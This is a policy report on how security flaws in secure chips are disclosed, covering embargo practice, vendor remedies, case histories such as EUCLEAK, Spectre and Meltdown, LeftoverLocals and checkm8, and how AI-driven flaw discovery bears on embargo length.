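# Disclosure of hardware vulnerabilities in secure chips, and what it would mean for governed AI chips

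## Why chip flaws are harder to disclose than software flaws

Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw in a product, usually to its maker first and to the public later. Software companies and security researchers have done this for decades and have settled into a rough routine. That routine works poorly for chips, and worst for secure chips, which are meant to keep their secrets even when an attacker holds them. Bank cards, passports and the small keys that people plug into a computer to prove their identity when logging in all contain secure chips. The same difficulties would apply to governed AI chips, which have built-in mechanisms that report or limit how their holders use them, and whose holders may want to defeat those mechanisms.

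There are three types of physical attack on chips. A side-channel attack recovers secrets from a chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. A fault attack disturbs a chip while it runs so that it makes an error the attacker can use. An invasive attack opens the chip and reads or alters its circuits directly.

A side-channel flaw that became public in September 2024 is a good running example. Thomas Roche, of the security laboratory NinjaLab, found that a cryptographic library from the German chipmaker Infineon leaked information through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. According to NinjaLab's *EUCLEAK*, an attacker can extract a secret key from a few minutes of measurement on the chip and use it to clone the login device that contains the chip. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 security evaluations at the highest level.

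### The parties

Academic groups or commercial laboratories usually find these flaws. Academics need publications for their careers, so they will want to write a paper about the work. A commercial laboratory sells its testing, so it may publish to build its reputation, as NinjaLab did, or give its findings to a client without publishing them.

The vendor, in this case Infineon, designs and sells the chip, and integrators build it into their own products. Yubico is an integrator, and its YubiKey is the best-known login key. Swissbit, which published *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), is another, and its iShield keys ran the same library. Integrators depend on the vendor for the repair but have to answer to their own customers for the damage.

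Many countries also have a national response team, a public office that receives reports and helps the parties deal with one another. The American team is part of CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, its analysts check a new report against existing ones, catalogue it and then work through the technical problem with the vendor. The older CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work since 1988.

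High-security chips also involve a certification body, such as Germany's BSI. It issues a certificate under Common Criteria, the international standard for such evaluations, based on a report from an evaluation laboratory that the vendor pays. The end user may be a traveller with a passport or a bank with millions of cards. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* uses the term "deployer" for whoever has to install the patch. With a chip, the deployer is often neither the vendor nor the person relying on the chip.

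### Publish, coordinate or keep quiet

CERT/CC sorts the finder's options by how much comes out, and to whom. Three positions matter most.

Immediate publication discloses all the details of a flaw at once, commonly with working attack code and sometimes without any warning to the vendor. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, the argument for it is that buyers learn the full extent of the problem, can press the vendor to act and can choose better next time. Other researchers can also reproduce the result, which a less detailed account may not allow. The drawback is that attackers read the same publication before anyone has a fix.

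The opposite choice is to keep a flaw secret permanently, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. Vendors like secrecy because it protects trade secrets and spares them bad press. Some finders like it too, because they hope attackers won't exploit a flaw that isn't made public. In a milder version, the vendor quietly tells only its own customers. CERT/CC considers that workable only if the vendor can reach every customer. A chip vendor might think it can, because it sells to a limited number of integrators, but those integrators have customers of their own, whom the vendor may never have heard of. It is nearly impossible to know whether secrecy works, because data on undisclosed flaws are kept secret too. The flaw Roche discovered had gone unreported for 14 years, which could mean that no attacker noticed it or that any who did kept quiet.

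Coordinated disclosure lies between the two. The finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a repair, and the flaw is published by agreement or when a deadline runs out (for software, researchers commonly expect 90 days). The finder can describe the flaw and the precautions while holding back the attack code for a time. People often call this "responsible" disclosure. CERT/CC objects in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that the word is too vague, because the responsible goal is to get a fix to users, and just telling the vendor may not achieve that.

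Two international standards codify the middle course. The current edition of ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers how a vendor receives reports and tells users about repairs. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers the vendor's internal work between those two steps, such as checking the report, developing the repair and deciding which staff may know. It calls for safeguards against premature disclosure and a target schedule for the repair.

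ISO/IEC 29147 and ISO/IEC 30111 both leave a great deal open. They are voluntary, and 29147 applies to vendors "who choose to practice vulnerability disclosure". Its introduction, printed in ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 29147:2018 (2019)*, states that no single process could suit every case. A vendor's published policy must include a preferred means of contact, but a disclosure timeline is optional. A further gap for secure chips is that the four roles 29147 defines (user, vendor, reporter and coordinator) include neither the evaluation laboratory nor the certification body. ISO/IEC 30111 mentions evaluators only as readers who may want to judge a vendor's procedures, and gives them no part in handling a flaw.

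ISO has marked both texts for revision. The 2019 edition of 30111 addressed only vendors, but the working draft that will replace it, retitled *Vulnerability handling and disclosure processes*, addresses anyone who handles vulnerabilities.

### What changes when the flaw is in a chip

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in how most modern processors guess which instructions come next. That April the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2018), an American policy organisation, announced a project on disclosing hardware vulnerabilities. The resulting report, *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure*, dates from 2019, judging by its database records, which run to February of that year. It is still a good account of how hardware disclosure differs from software disclosure.

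The Center compares Spectre and Meltdown with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a software library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Heartbleed was easy to exploit but simple to repair. The maintainers corrected the library, and software makers adopted the new version. Repairing Spectre and Meltdown, which were hard to exploit, was much more difficult. AMD, Arm and Intel each took a different approach, and a complete repair could involve the processor's microcode (its low-level instructions), the device's firmware and the operating system.

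The Center identifies three ways that hardware flaws differ from software flaws. Repairs may need work at several layers of a system at once. More organisations have to take part, including device makers, operating-system and virtualisation companies, and cloud providers. And the chip vendor often cannot deliver the repair itself, because it has no direct contact with the people who own the devices. Vendors and users have also had less practice with hardware flaws, perhaps because these make up a small share of reported vulnerabilities. The Center reviewed three months of entries in the US National Vulnerability Database and judged that between 7.5 and 12.5 percent concerned hardware. This is a rough count because the database does not label entries that way.

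Secure chips share these problems and add others. A chip takes years to design and then stays on sale for years more, often with code from older models. A report may therefore concern a product that the vendor has partly retired but customers still carry. Kathleen Trimble-Noble, who ran Intel's product-security response and bug bounty, wrote in SC Media that the age of the systems and their complex supply chains and dependencies make hardware weaknesses harder to repair and disclose than software ones.

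One chip also ends up inside many products. Some years before EUCLEAK, Infineon had to warn its customers of a different flaw in its library, which weakened the keys its chips generated. Yubico's *Infineon RSA Key Generation Issue* records that the flaw affected security chips in millions of computers, as well as products from several makers of smart cards and login keys. Yubico learned of it from Infineon. An integrator in that position cannot examine the vendor's code, so it has to rely on the vendor to say which products the flaw affects and how badly. With EUCLEAK, NinjaLab believed that every existing version of the library was vulnerable and pointed to passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars as uses of the chips, but it had not tested the attack on any of those.

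Chip flaws are also harder to verify. Anyone with a laptop can usually confirm a software bug from a good report, but confirming EUCLEAK requires the device, measuring equipment and an engineer who understands both electronics and cryptography. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced it at a client's request in two weeks, with some equipment that the team built itself. That is quick, but this was a specialist team following a published account. Before publication, few people besides the vendor can tell whether a finder's claim is sound, which gives the vendor a strong advantage in arguing about severity. Publication removes most of the difficulty for both honest testers and thieves.

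### What a vendor can do about it

A vendor with a confirmed flaw has six possible remedies, which it can combine. No standard specifies how long any of them should take. The times below are orders of magnitude, except the figure for the library, which comes from Infineon's case.

| Remedy | What changes | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to users | How people store, use or retire the device | Days |
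| Firmware update | Code on the device, if the device accepts new code | Weeks to months |
| New cryptographic library | The vendor's encryption code, which integrators must then build into their own products | About three months for Infineon to write and test; certification comes on top |
| Microcode update | Low-level instructions inside a processor | Months, because device makers test it on each model |
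| Replacement | The user receives a new device | Months to years |
| New silicon | The circuit itself, in future chips only | A year or more |

Some secure chips permit none of the quicker repairs. Even where a repair exists, the process can take longer than the table suggests, as the Infineon case shows. Roche's disclosure began on 19 April 2024, and on 26 July, a respectable fourteen weeks later, Infineon confirmed that it had a tested patch, as SC Media reported. But when NinjaLab published in September, the patched library had not, to NinjaLab's knowledge, passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A software company can ship a correction on the day it works, but the vendor of a certified chip may have to choose between a corrected product without a certificate and a certified product with a known flaw. Many of its customers, especially governments, can buy only certified products.

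The patch also did nothing for YubiKeys already in use. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware after production, according to Yubico support pages cited in heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*. There is a good reason for this design, since it leaves attackers no update channel to abuse. Yubico had already moved new keys to its own cryptographic library in May 2024, so soon after Roche's first report that the work must have started earlier. For older keys, the only options were to replace them or advise their owners.

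Microcode updates pass through more companies before they reach users. The processor maker writes them, but historically they have gone out through computer manufacturers, and sometimes through operating-system makers or directly to cloud providers. The Center notes that each of these companies has to test an update on its own products first. Secure chips have a shorter distribution chain than processors and fewer layers of other companies' software on top, but certification can take up the time saved.

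Advising users is the easiest remedy and is sometimes enough. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the flaw in its security keys as moderate, because an attacker needs physical possession of the key, specialised equipment and some knowledge of the targeted accounts. NinjaLab agreed that using an affected key was still safer than using none. Advice fails when people have no alternative to the flawed product. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) recalls that CERT/CC caused controversy in 2004 merely by suggesting that people use a different browser, and asks readers to imagine being told to use a different phone, car or bank.

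### The Center's recommendations

The Center made six recommendations. Disclosure should still aim first to reduce the risk to end users. Only people needed for the work should learn of a flaw early. Hardware and software companies should work together to fix flaws faster. Hardware vendors should work with their partners to enforce embargoes, periods when those who know of a flaw agree to keep it secret. Vendors should also teach policymakers how the process works and get more users to install available fixes.

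Most of this is sensible, though it mostly suits vendors too. The Center believes the existing process "works well", and it teaches policymakers partly to prevent laws that would interfere with that process. It argues that governments should not routinely learn of a flaw before publication, because some might exploit it and because telling one government creates pressure to tell others. The evidence is also thin. Apart from the database count, the argument relies heavily on Spectre and Meltdown, which are flaws in general-purpose processors.

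That matters for its claim that publishing a flaw before a repair exists may have little value, since end users can do little by themselves. This is largely true for a processor in a rented server. But the owner of a login key can lock it away, cancel it as soon as it goes missing or buy another make, and an integrator can change supplier, if they know about the flaw.

A newer official guide, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), is more skeptical of secrecy than the Center. In it, CISA and its partners in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain tell suppliers to avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements and silent fixes. They add that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. They wrote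 mainly for software makers, but the warning applies more strongly to chips, because a repair that needs a dozen companies and most of a year leaves more time for independent discovery and more people who could leak. The Center recommends keeping the group small and imposing consequences on partners who break the agreement, but not on researchers who reported the flaw and chose to coordinate. It also acknowledges that the group may need to extend well beyond the large companies.

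## How an embargo on a chip flaw works

An embargo depends more on trust than on law. Security staff mark shared documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that show who may see the information. Red means named recipients only; amber means an organisation and those of its clients who need to know; green means a trusted community; and "clear" means anyone. The technology site Hackaday pointed out in autumn 2026, after two embargoes failed in one week, that the labels have no legal force. They work only if every recipient respects them.

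### From first report to joint release

The process starts when the finder sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, often with code that demonstrates it. A finder who wants a deadline normally sets it in this first message. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, puts a deadline in every report and sends the report only to whoever has to develop the fix. In its disclosure FAQ, the team says it normally refuses to share reports with other affected organisations because it has seen such sharing cause leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include (Google Project Zero, 2019).

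The vendor should then acknowledge the report. If it doesn't, the finder can ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact the vendor. Anthropic, an AI company whose Claude models now find many flaws, has waited 30 days before asking a coordinator. For reports made from January 2027 on, it will aim to wait 15 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

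Next, the vendor's engineers try to reproduce the flaw and work out which of their chips have it. If they decide that the flaw is not real or not worth fixing, Project Zero publishes the report along with its own assessment of the vendor's answer. Vendors therefore have a reason to check carefully before they reject a report.

If the flaw is real, other chipmakers with similar designs have to be told, along with every company that must write or test part of the fix. Each added company contributes useful engineers but also makes a leak more likely.

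A vendor may ask for more time, and the finder decides whether to agree. Google had extended Project Zero's disclosure deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases when the team last updated its FAQ in July 2025. Four of those involved flaws that attackers were already using, for which the normal deadline is seven days. The other six were extensions to the ordinary 90-day deadline, and five of them concerned chips: one for Spectre and Meltdown, and four for flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems, the chips that connect a phone to the mobile network.

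Finally, the parties agree on a date, and on that day the vendor publishes its advisory, the integrators release their updates and the finder publishes the technical details.

### The default clocks

CISA's 45-day rule applies only to uncooperative vendors, though people often take it for a general deadline. If a vendor doesn't respond or won't commit to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after it first tried to contact the vendor, with or without a patch. With a cooperative vendor, the date is negotiable and depends on whether the flaw is already public, how dangerous it is to critical infrastructure, and how long customers need to test and install the repair.

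Project Zero's disclosure deadline applies to all vendors and is getting shorter. Until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details 30 days after the patch came out. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor that patched on day 47 would have had the details published on day 77. A vendor that was nearly ready at day 90 could ask for a 14-day grace period. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reported that on 13 November the team dropped both the 30-day wait and the grace period. It now publishes 90 days after the report, whether or not a fix exists. The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

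Anthropic announced its own cut three days later. From January 2027, vendors will have 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Project Zero doesn't adjust its deadline for severity. It argues that severity changes how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

Both organisations make exceptions to these limits for some products that are hard to fix. Project Zero may still allow extra time for hardware flaws on rare occasions, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic will agree a timeline with the vendor when a fix is hard to deploy or requires a change to a technical standard.

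Chip embargoes run over mainly because so many companies sit between the vendor and the user. Tim Willis of Project Zero calls the first part of the delay the "upstream patch gap", when the chip vendor has a fix but the companies that build on the chip haven't yet put it into their products. In July 2025 he announced a trial to shorten this gap (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the vendor's name, the affected product and the deadline, but no technical details. The companies that build on the chip would then know to ask their supplier about it. That could save weeks for a company like Yubico, which learned of one Infineon flaw only when Infineon told it.

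Smartphones provide the best data on how often chip vendors miss the usual 90-day deadline. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) examines 3,676 flaws in 437 chipset models from the four manufacturers that supply nearly all Android phones, and finds that vendors seldom met the deadline. Manufacturers reuse code, so the same flaw often appears in several generations of chips, and a single flaw can affect hundreds or thousands of phone models. The chip manufacturer has to write the patch, and each phone maker then has to work out which of its phones need it, combine it with its own version of Android and send out the update. Phone chipsets are much more complex than the chip in a bank card, so the numbers may not carry over, but the division of work is similar.

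The process goes faster when one company controls most of the chain. In November 2025 Project Zero reported a flaw in the driver for a video processor in Google's Pixel 10 phone. Google, which designs the phone and its main chip and leads the development of Android, released a patch after 71 days, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

### Spectre and Meltdown

Project Zero reported Spectre and Meltdown to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months later.

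Intel then told a small group of large customers about the flaws. Press reports in January 2018 said the group included Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel did not tell the US government's response team, as it acknowledged in a letter to lawmakers that February. Many smaller cloud providers and the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, learned of the flaws along with the public. Intel's choice had some logic, because the companies it told had the most machines to protect. But competitors that weren't told had to start their repairs when their largest rivals had nearly finished.

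The embargo ended on 3 January, six days before the agreed date. Linux developers had been adding a large and oddly urgent change to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Outsiders noticed, guessed at the reason and began to publish, and the companies had to go public before some of their repairs were ready. Linux developers work in public, so the repair itself revealed that something was wrong, without anyone having to break a promise.

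Several teams had also found Meltdown independently, including one at Graz University of Technology in Austria. Daniel Gruss, a member of that team, told Dark Reading (*Could Intel Have Fixed Spectre & Meltdown Bugs Earlier?*, 2024) that his group had reported a related side channel to Intel in 2016. He said Intel could have found Spectre two years earlier if its engineers had tested the report for longer and on more machines.

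"Two years" is a little too long, since Intel received Project Zero's report in June 2017, at most 18 months after Gruss's. The importance of a report is also easier to see once someone has found the larger flaw behind it. Even so, embargo dates leave out the kind of delay he complained about. The count for Spectre and Meltdown starts in June 2017, when Intel accepted that it had a serious problem, so it excludes any time a vendor spent underestimating an earlier report. Gruss added that Intel now takes every report very seriously. He was about to give a joint talk with an Intel researcher, which may have influenced him, but he had also just criticised the company on the record.

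### The Linux kernel's procedure

Linux developers now have a written process for such cases, *Embargoed hardware issues*, which sets up a small hardware security team separate from the one that handles ordinary kernel flaws. As of October 2025 its members were Linux creator Linus Torvalds, Greg Kroah-Hartman and Thomas Gleixner. The finder or chip vendor writes to the team on an encrypted mailing list, describes the flaw and names the hardware known to have it.

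The team opens a new encrypted mailing list for that flaw and proposes a few developers who know the relevant code. The reporting party lists every other organisation that knows or should be told about the flaw, so the developers can talk to those organisations and bring in their experts. The developers then write and review patches much as they usually do, but in a private code repository. They may not discuss the flaw anywhere else or use their employers' shared computers to build and test the patches.

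Chip vendors usually want everyone in an embargo to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The Linux kernel's security team can't, because it isn't a formal body. A commenter in LWN's *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018) described such agreements as asking volunteers to accept legal liability to fix the vendor's mistake. The team offers a memorandum of understanding instead. Every developer promises to keep the information confidential, and anyone who breaks the promise loses access to that case and all future ones. This threat matters to kernel developers because they depend on their standing with one another. It would matter much less to a company that expects to take part in only one embargo.

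The procedure also limits the vendor's control over who is told about the flaw. If the developers need another expert whose employer isn't on the list, they tell the reporting party, which has five working days to object and must have a compelling reason. If it doesn't answer, the expert joins. When the embargo ends, everyone gets the patches at the same time.

The Linux kernel developers ask for the shortest embargo that lets everyone develop and test the fix, and they object to extending it for a conference talk. They want it short because the public version of Linux changes every day, and each extra week means more work to keep the secret patches compatible with it. Academics who find flaws often plan to present them at a particular conference, so the length of the embargo frequently causes friction.

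Secure chips have no equivalent procedure. Their code is usually proprietary, and outside developers don't help fix flaws, so the vendor can decide alone who needs to know.

### LeftoverLocals

A finder who suspects that several vendors share a flaw can ask a coordinator to bring the other vendors into the embargo. Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits did this in September 2023, when they found that some graphics processors (GPUs) don't clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read data that another had left there. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes a demonstration in which this was enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user of the same machine.

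The researchers worked through CERT/CC, which contacted seven GPU vendors: NVIDIA, Apple, AMD, Arm, Intel, Qualcomm and Imagination. The embargo lasted 125 days, until 16 January 2024, and the vendors used the time very differently.

NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that the flaw didn't affect their chips. Imagination released a fix to its customers in December. Qualcomm had patched some devices. Two weeks after publication, AMD's chips were still vulnerable and the company was looking at possible fixes. Apple didn't respond to several attempts to reach it until 13 January, three days before publication. Some of its devices already had a fix, but a MacBook Air that the researchers tested did not. Intel never replied, though the researchers found no problem on the two Intel GPUs they tested.

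More time might have helped AMD, but it is hard to see how it would have helped a vendor that didn't answer for most of the period. A fixed date at least kept the slowest company from deciding when the other companies' customers would find out. Users could do little in the meantime. Programmers could make their GPU software clear the memory after each use, but the researchers acknowledged that many would find this difficult.

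Telling more people about the flaw did improve the findings. The researchers hadn't seen it on the Imagination GPUs they tested, but Google confirmed that some Imagination GPUs had it. Academics had described similar leaks on NVIDIA's GPUs years before, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect this is one reason NVIDIA's chips weren't affected.

### Hertzbleed

Modern processors change speed according to how much power they are using, which depends partly on the data they are handling. An attacker can therefore sometimes learn about secret data just by timing the work, even from another computer. This side-channel flaw is called Hertzbleed.

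Researchers at three American universities reported the Hertzbleed flaw to Intel, Cloudflare and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2021. Intel asked them to keep it secret until 10 May 2022, then asked for more time, and they agreed on 14 June. AMD learned of the flaw only in the first quarter of 2022. The embargo with Intel lasted between eight and a half and eleven and a half months, at least about three times the usual 90 days.

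When the Hertzbleed embargo ended, Intel released no patch. It published guidance to help software developers protect their encryption code and rated the flaw as medium severity, although it affected all Intel processors. The researchers' website had a question about why Intel wanted such a long embargo if it wasn't going to issue patches. The answer was "Ask Intel." TechTarget put the question to Intel for its article *Hertzbleed disclosure raises questions for Intel* (2022). A spokesperson replied that Intel had found the issue first and referred to a blog post, in which an Intel director said the attack wasn't practical outside a laboratory and that Intel had shared its findings with other chipmakers. The researchers called the security implications "significant" but declined to discuss the process further.

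Intel may have needed the time to consult those other chipmakers, and if the attack is as impractical as Intel says, the delay probably did little harm. But a long embargo on a flaw that the vendor doesn't intend to patch mainly protects the vendor. The usual argument for an embargo, that publication before a patch helps only attackers, doesn't apply here because the defence was advice to programmers, who couldn't follow it until Intel published it.

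### How embargoes fail

Most embargo failures in 2026 were mistakes rather than deliberate leaks. In one, someone reported a batch of Linux kernel flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one.

An embargo can end early, as it did for a flaw in network booting that became public in October 2026. When a server starts, it runs firmware called UEFI, which can fetch the operating system over the network. Nearly every firmware maker builds on the same open-source code, TianoCore EDK II. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found a 16-year-old error in this code that could let an attacker on the network take over a machine as it boots. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that they had arranged to keep the flaw private until January 2027.

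The firmware company AMI then posted a fix as a public request to change the shared code. The Spanish-language blog Desde Linux, in *Un fallo en el arranque PXE permite eludir Secure Boot*, describes the posting as an engineer's accident. Once the researchers noticed it, the TianoCore project had little choice but to publish an advisory. According to the blog, it did so on 22 October. That was at least ten weeks before the agreed date.

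The fix itself disclosed the flaw. Project Zero has long held that a public patch usually amounts to public disclosure, because skilled attackers can work backwards from the corrected code to the error. Attackers could read the correction while firmware makers still had to build it into their own products and server makers still had to distribute it. The risk applies only while machines boot over the network, owners can switch that feature off, and neither site reported any attacks at the time. But some of the affected machines no longer receive updates and will probably stay vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

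The accident was possible because the flaw was in firmware. A fix to the silicon would have gone to a factory rather than a public website. The same mistake could happen with any secure chip whose vendor fixes flaws through shared code or sends early fixes to many integrators.

Outsiders can also end an embargo by finding the flaw independently. Vendors used to worry little about this. Another LWN commenter made a good case in 2018 that if a flaw has gone unnoticed for years, nobody is likely to find it in the few months of an embargo. By that reasoning, it was safe to keep an error that had gone unnoticed for 16 years secret until January.

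### What AI does to the safe length

The commenter's argument assumes a constant rate of discovery, but the rate has risen. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic has reported more and more cases of different people finding the same flaw. Google reports in *Expanding Transparency* that it receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023, though part of that increase must reflect a larger total number of reports. Torvalds goes further and treats any flaw found with AI as already public.

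The rate of rediscovery matters so much for chips because an increase in it reduces a long embargo's chance of lasting far more than a short one's. Suppose that each month there is a fixed chance, p, that somebody else finds the flaw. The chance that nobody else finds it for n months is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p rises from 2 to 10 percent, the chance for a seven-month embargo, like the one on Spectre and Meltdown, falls from about 87 to 48 percent, while the chance for a one-month embargo falls only from 98 to 90 percent. These values of p are only illustrations, and not everyone who finds a flaw will misuse it.

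The best evidence so far on what happens when defenders get the stronger tools comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, November 2026), a study of Project Glasswing. In this programme, Anthropic gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was much better at finding software flaws than anything on the market. The study compared 13 of these companies with Chinese technology companies, which could not use the model. After the programme started in April 2026, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese companies. They took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

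Attackers did not benefit from the extra disclosures. Before the programme, they exploited about 1.4 percent of these companies' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies, mostly because fewer flaws were already being exploited when the flaws were published. Most likely, these companies were finding flaws before attackers did.

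This suggests that vendors with good tools can handle more reports without slowing down, which supports short embargoes. It is less reassuring about long ones. The companies had a model that attackers presumably did not, but that advantage will shrink as similar models spread, and other people may use those models to find flaws that are still waiting for a repair. Anthropic chose the participants, and they are among the richest software makers in the world, so a smaller vendor might not keep up. Mosk also counted only disclosed flaws. By July, Glasswing's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Anthropic figures reported in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

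Attackers are also quicker once a flaw is public. Google's threat researchers found that, within four days of a flaw's disclosure, one group exploited it. An AI agent had discovered the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But attackers used only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Critics of the shorter deadlines doubt that the people fixing the flaws can keep up. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects some software maintainers to "burn out and give up". Vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones. Chip vendors have a stronger objection, because AI can help write a patch but can't speed up chip manufacturing or get a phone maker to test an update.

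AI probably threatens some chip embargoes more than others. Mosk notes that models are best at finding memory errors, because a crash automatically confirms the error. Firmware, drivers and the code on a secure chip can all contain such errors. With only the code, though, a model might flag a possible side-channel leak like EUCLEAK but couldn't prove it. Vendors may therefore have reason to accept much shorter embargoes on flaws in a chip's code than on flaws in the physical behaviour of its circuits.

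### How long the embargoes lasted

The table shows the number of days from the first report to publication, or to the patch for the Pixel 10. ROCA is the earlier Infineon flaw in key generation. The LeftoverLocals start date is the publication date minus 125 days. For the Exynos modems, Project Zero gives the number of days but not the dates. Ranges appear where the researchers named only the quarter in which they reported the flaw.

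| Case | First report | Publication | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | 1 February 2017 | 16 October 2017 | 257 |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 1 June 2017 | 3 January 2018 | 216 |
| Hertzbleed (Intel) | July to September 2021 | 14 June 2022 | 257 to 348 |
| Hertzbleed (AMD) | January to March 2022 | 14 June 2022 | 75 to 164 |
| Exynos modems, first flaw | – | – | 174 |
| Exynos modems, three others | – | – | 136 |
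| LeftoverLocals | 13 September 2023 | 16 January 2024 | 125 |
| EUCLEAK | 19 April 2024 | 3 September 2024 | 137 |
| Pixel 10 video driver | November 2025 | February 2026 (patch) | 71 |

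## Flaws that cannot be patched

An unpatchable flaw is in a chip's silicon or in code permanently written into it, so no update can remove the flaw from chips already sold. The code at fault is often the boot ROM, the first instructions a chip runs when it switches on. Manufacturers make this code read-only because the device relies on it to check everything that loads afterwards.

An embargo on an ordinary flaw ends when the fix is ready. An unpatchable flaw has no such date, but an embargo can still give people time to limit the harm. The vendor can correct the next version of the chip and stop making the old one. Integrators can work out which of their products contain it, and can sometimes change the software around the chip so that the flaw does less damage. Someone also has to write advice for owners. For example, owners of graphics cards can reduce the risk from Rowhammer, a weakness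 in the memory chips themselves, by switching on error correction. Apart from producing the new chip, this work takes weeks or a few months. But no embargo can last until every owner is safe, because that happens only when the last flawed chip is scrapped.

### The Nintendo Switch

Katherine Temkin, of the Switch-hacking group ReSwitched, found an error in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in Nintendo's Switch console. Anyone with physical access to the console could use the error to run their own program before the chip's protections took effect and to read secrets stored in the chip. In her report, *Vulnerability Disclosure* (2018), Temkin estimated that the error affected every Tegra chip older than the X2.

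She told both Nvidia and Nintendo, according to Threatpost, and planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or sooner if another group released a working attack. If she allowed the customary 90 days, she notified them in mid-March. She already had reason to think other groups had found the flaw, and one of them was advertising a product based on it. She thought prompt publication would narrow the gap in knowledge between the people who had the attack and the public, and let users judge their own risk.

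Temkin proposed a small correction for new chips but had none for devices "already in consumer hands". Tegra chips have a way to correct boot-ROM errors, but the manufacturer permanently locks it before the device is sold. She could only suggest telling consumers about the flaw, so they could switch to other devices if they were able to.

She published on 23 April, 53 days before her deadline, with demonstration code, as The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported. Another hacking group, fail0verflow, released its own version at about the same time. It had found the flaw independently and, according to Android Authority, had agreed with Google to wait 90 days, until 25 April. The flaw was therefore under two embargoes at once, with different companies and different end dates.

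Both groups had doubts about publishing. Softpedia News' *An unpatchable flaw was found in Nvidia Tegra X1 chip* (2018) quotes Temkin as writing that the number of affected devices "significantly complicated the ethics". fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* explains that the group had been wary of publishing earlier console flaws because people might use them mainly for piracy. This time it thought the error was so obvious that another group was bound to publish it, perhaps one that sold piracy hardware.

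Nintendo had shipped about 15 million consoles by then, according to HotHardware's *Every Nintendo Switch Now Hackable Thanks To An Unpatchable NVIDIA Tegra Exploit*. It could fix the consoles it had not yet built, and later did. Nvidia declined to comment to Threatpost.

Few Switch owners needed protection from the flaw. It let them back up their saved games, which Nintendo had restricted, and it mainly hurt Nintendo and the companies that sell games for the console. Temkin's advice to change devices was more relevant to people who relied on Tegra chips in other products to protect secrets. Moving to the newer X2 wouldn't have been a lasting solution for them. Red Hot Cyber reports that another researcher later found a serious flaw in the USB recovery code of that chip's boot ROM, which Nvidia can't fix with an update either.

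### Apple's boot code

On 27 September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple's A5 to A11 chips. The flaw affected every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the total number of affected devices in the hundreds of millions. Owners learned of the flaw on the day the attack code came out.

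Apple had known about the error for longer. iClarified reports that the company patched it in the summer of 2018 and that axi0mX found it by studying the patch. Apple could correct the error only in the later stages of its startup software, which a phone can update, so it remained in the boot ROM. For more than a year, anyone who studied Apple's updates carefully could have found a permanent flaw in phones whose owners had heard nothing about it. axi0mX told the public, but an intelligence agency or a company that sells phone-hacking tools would have had strong reason to keep it secret.

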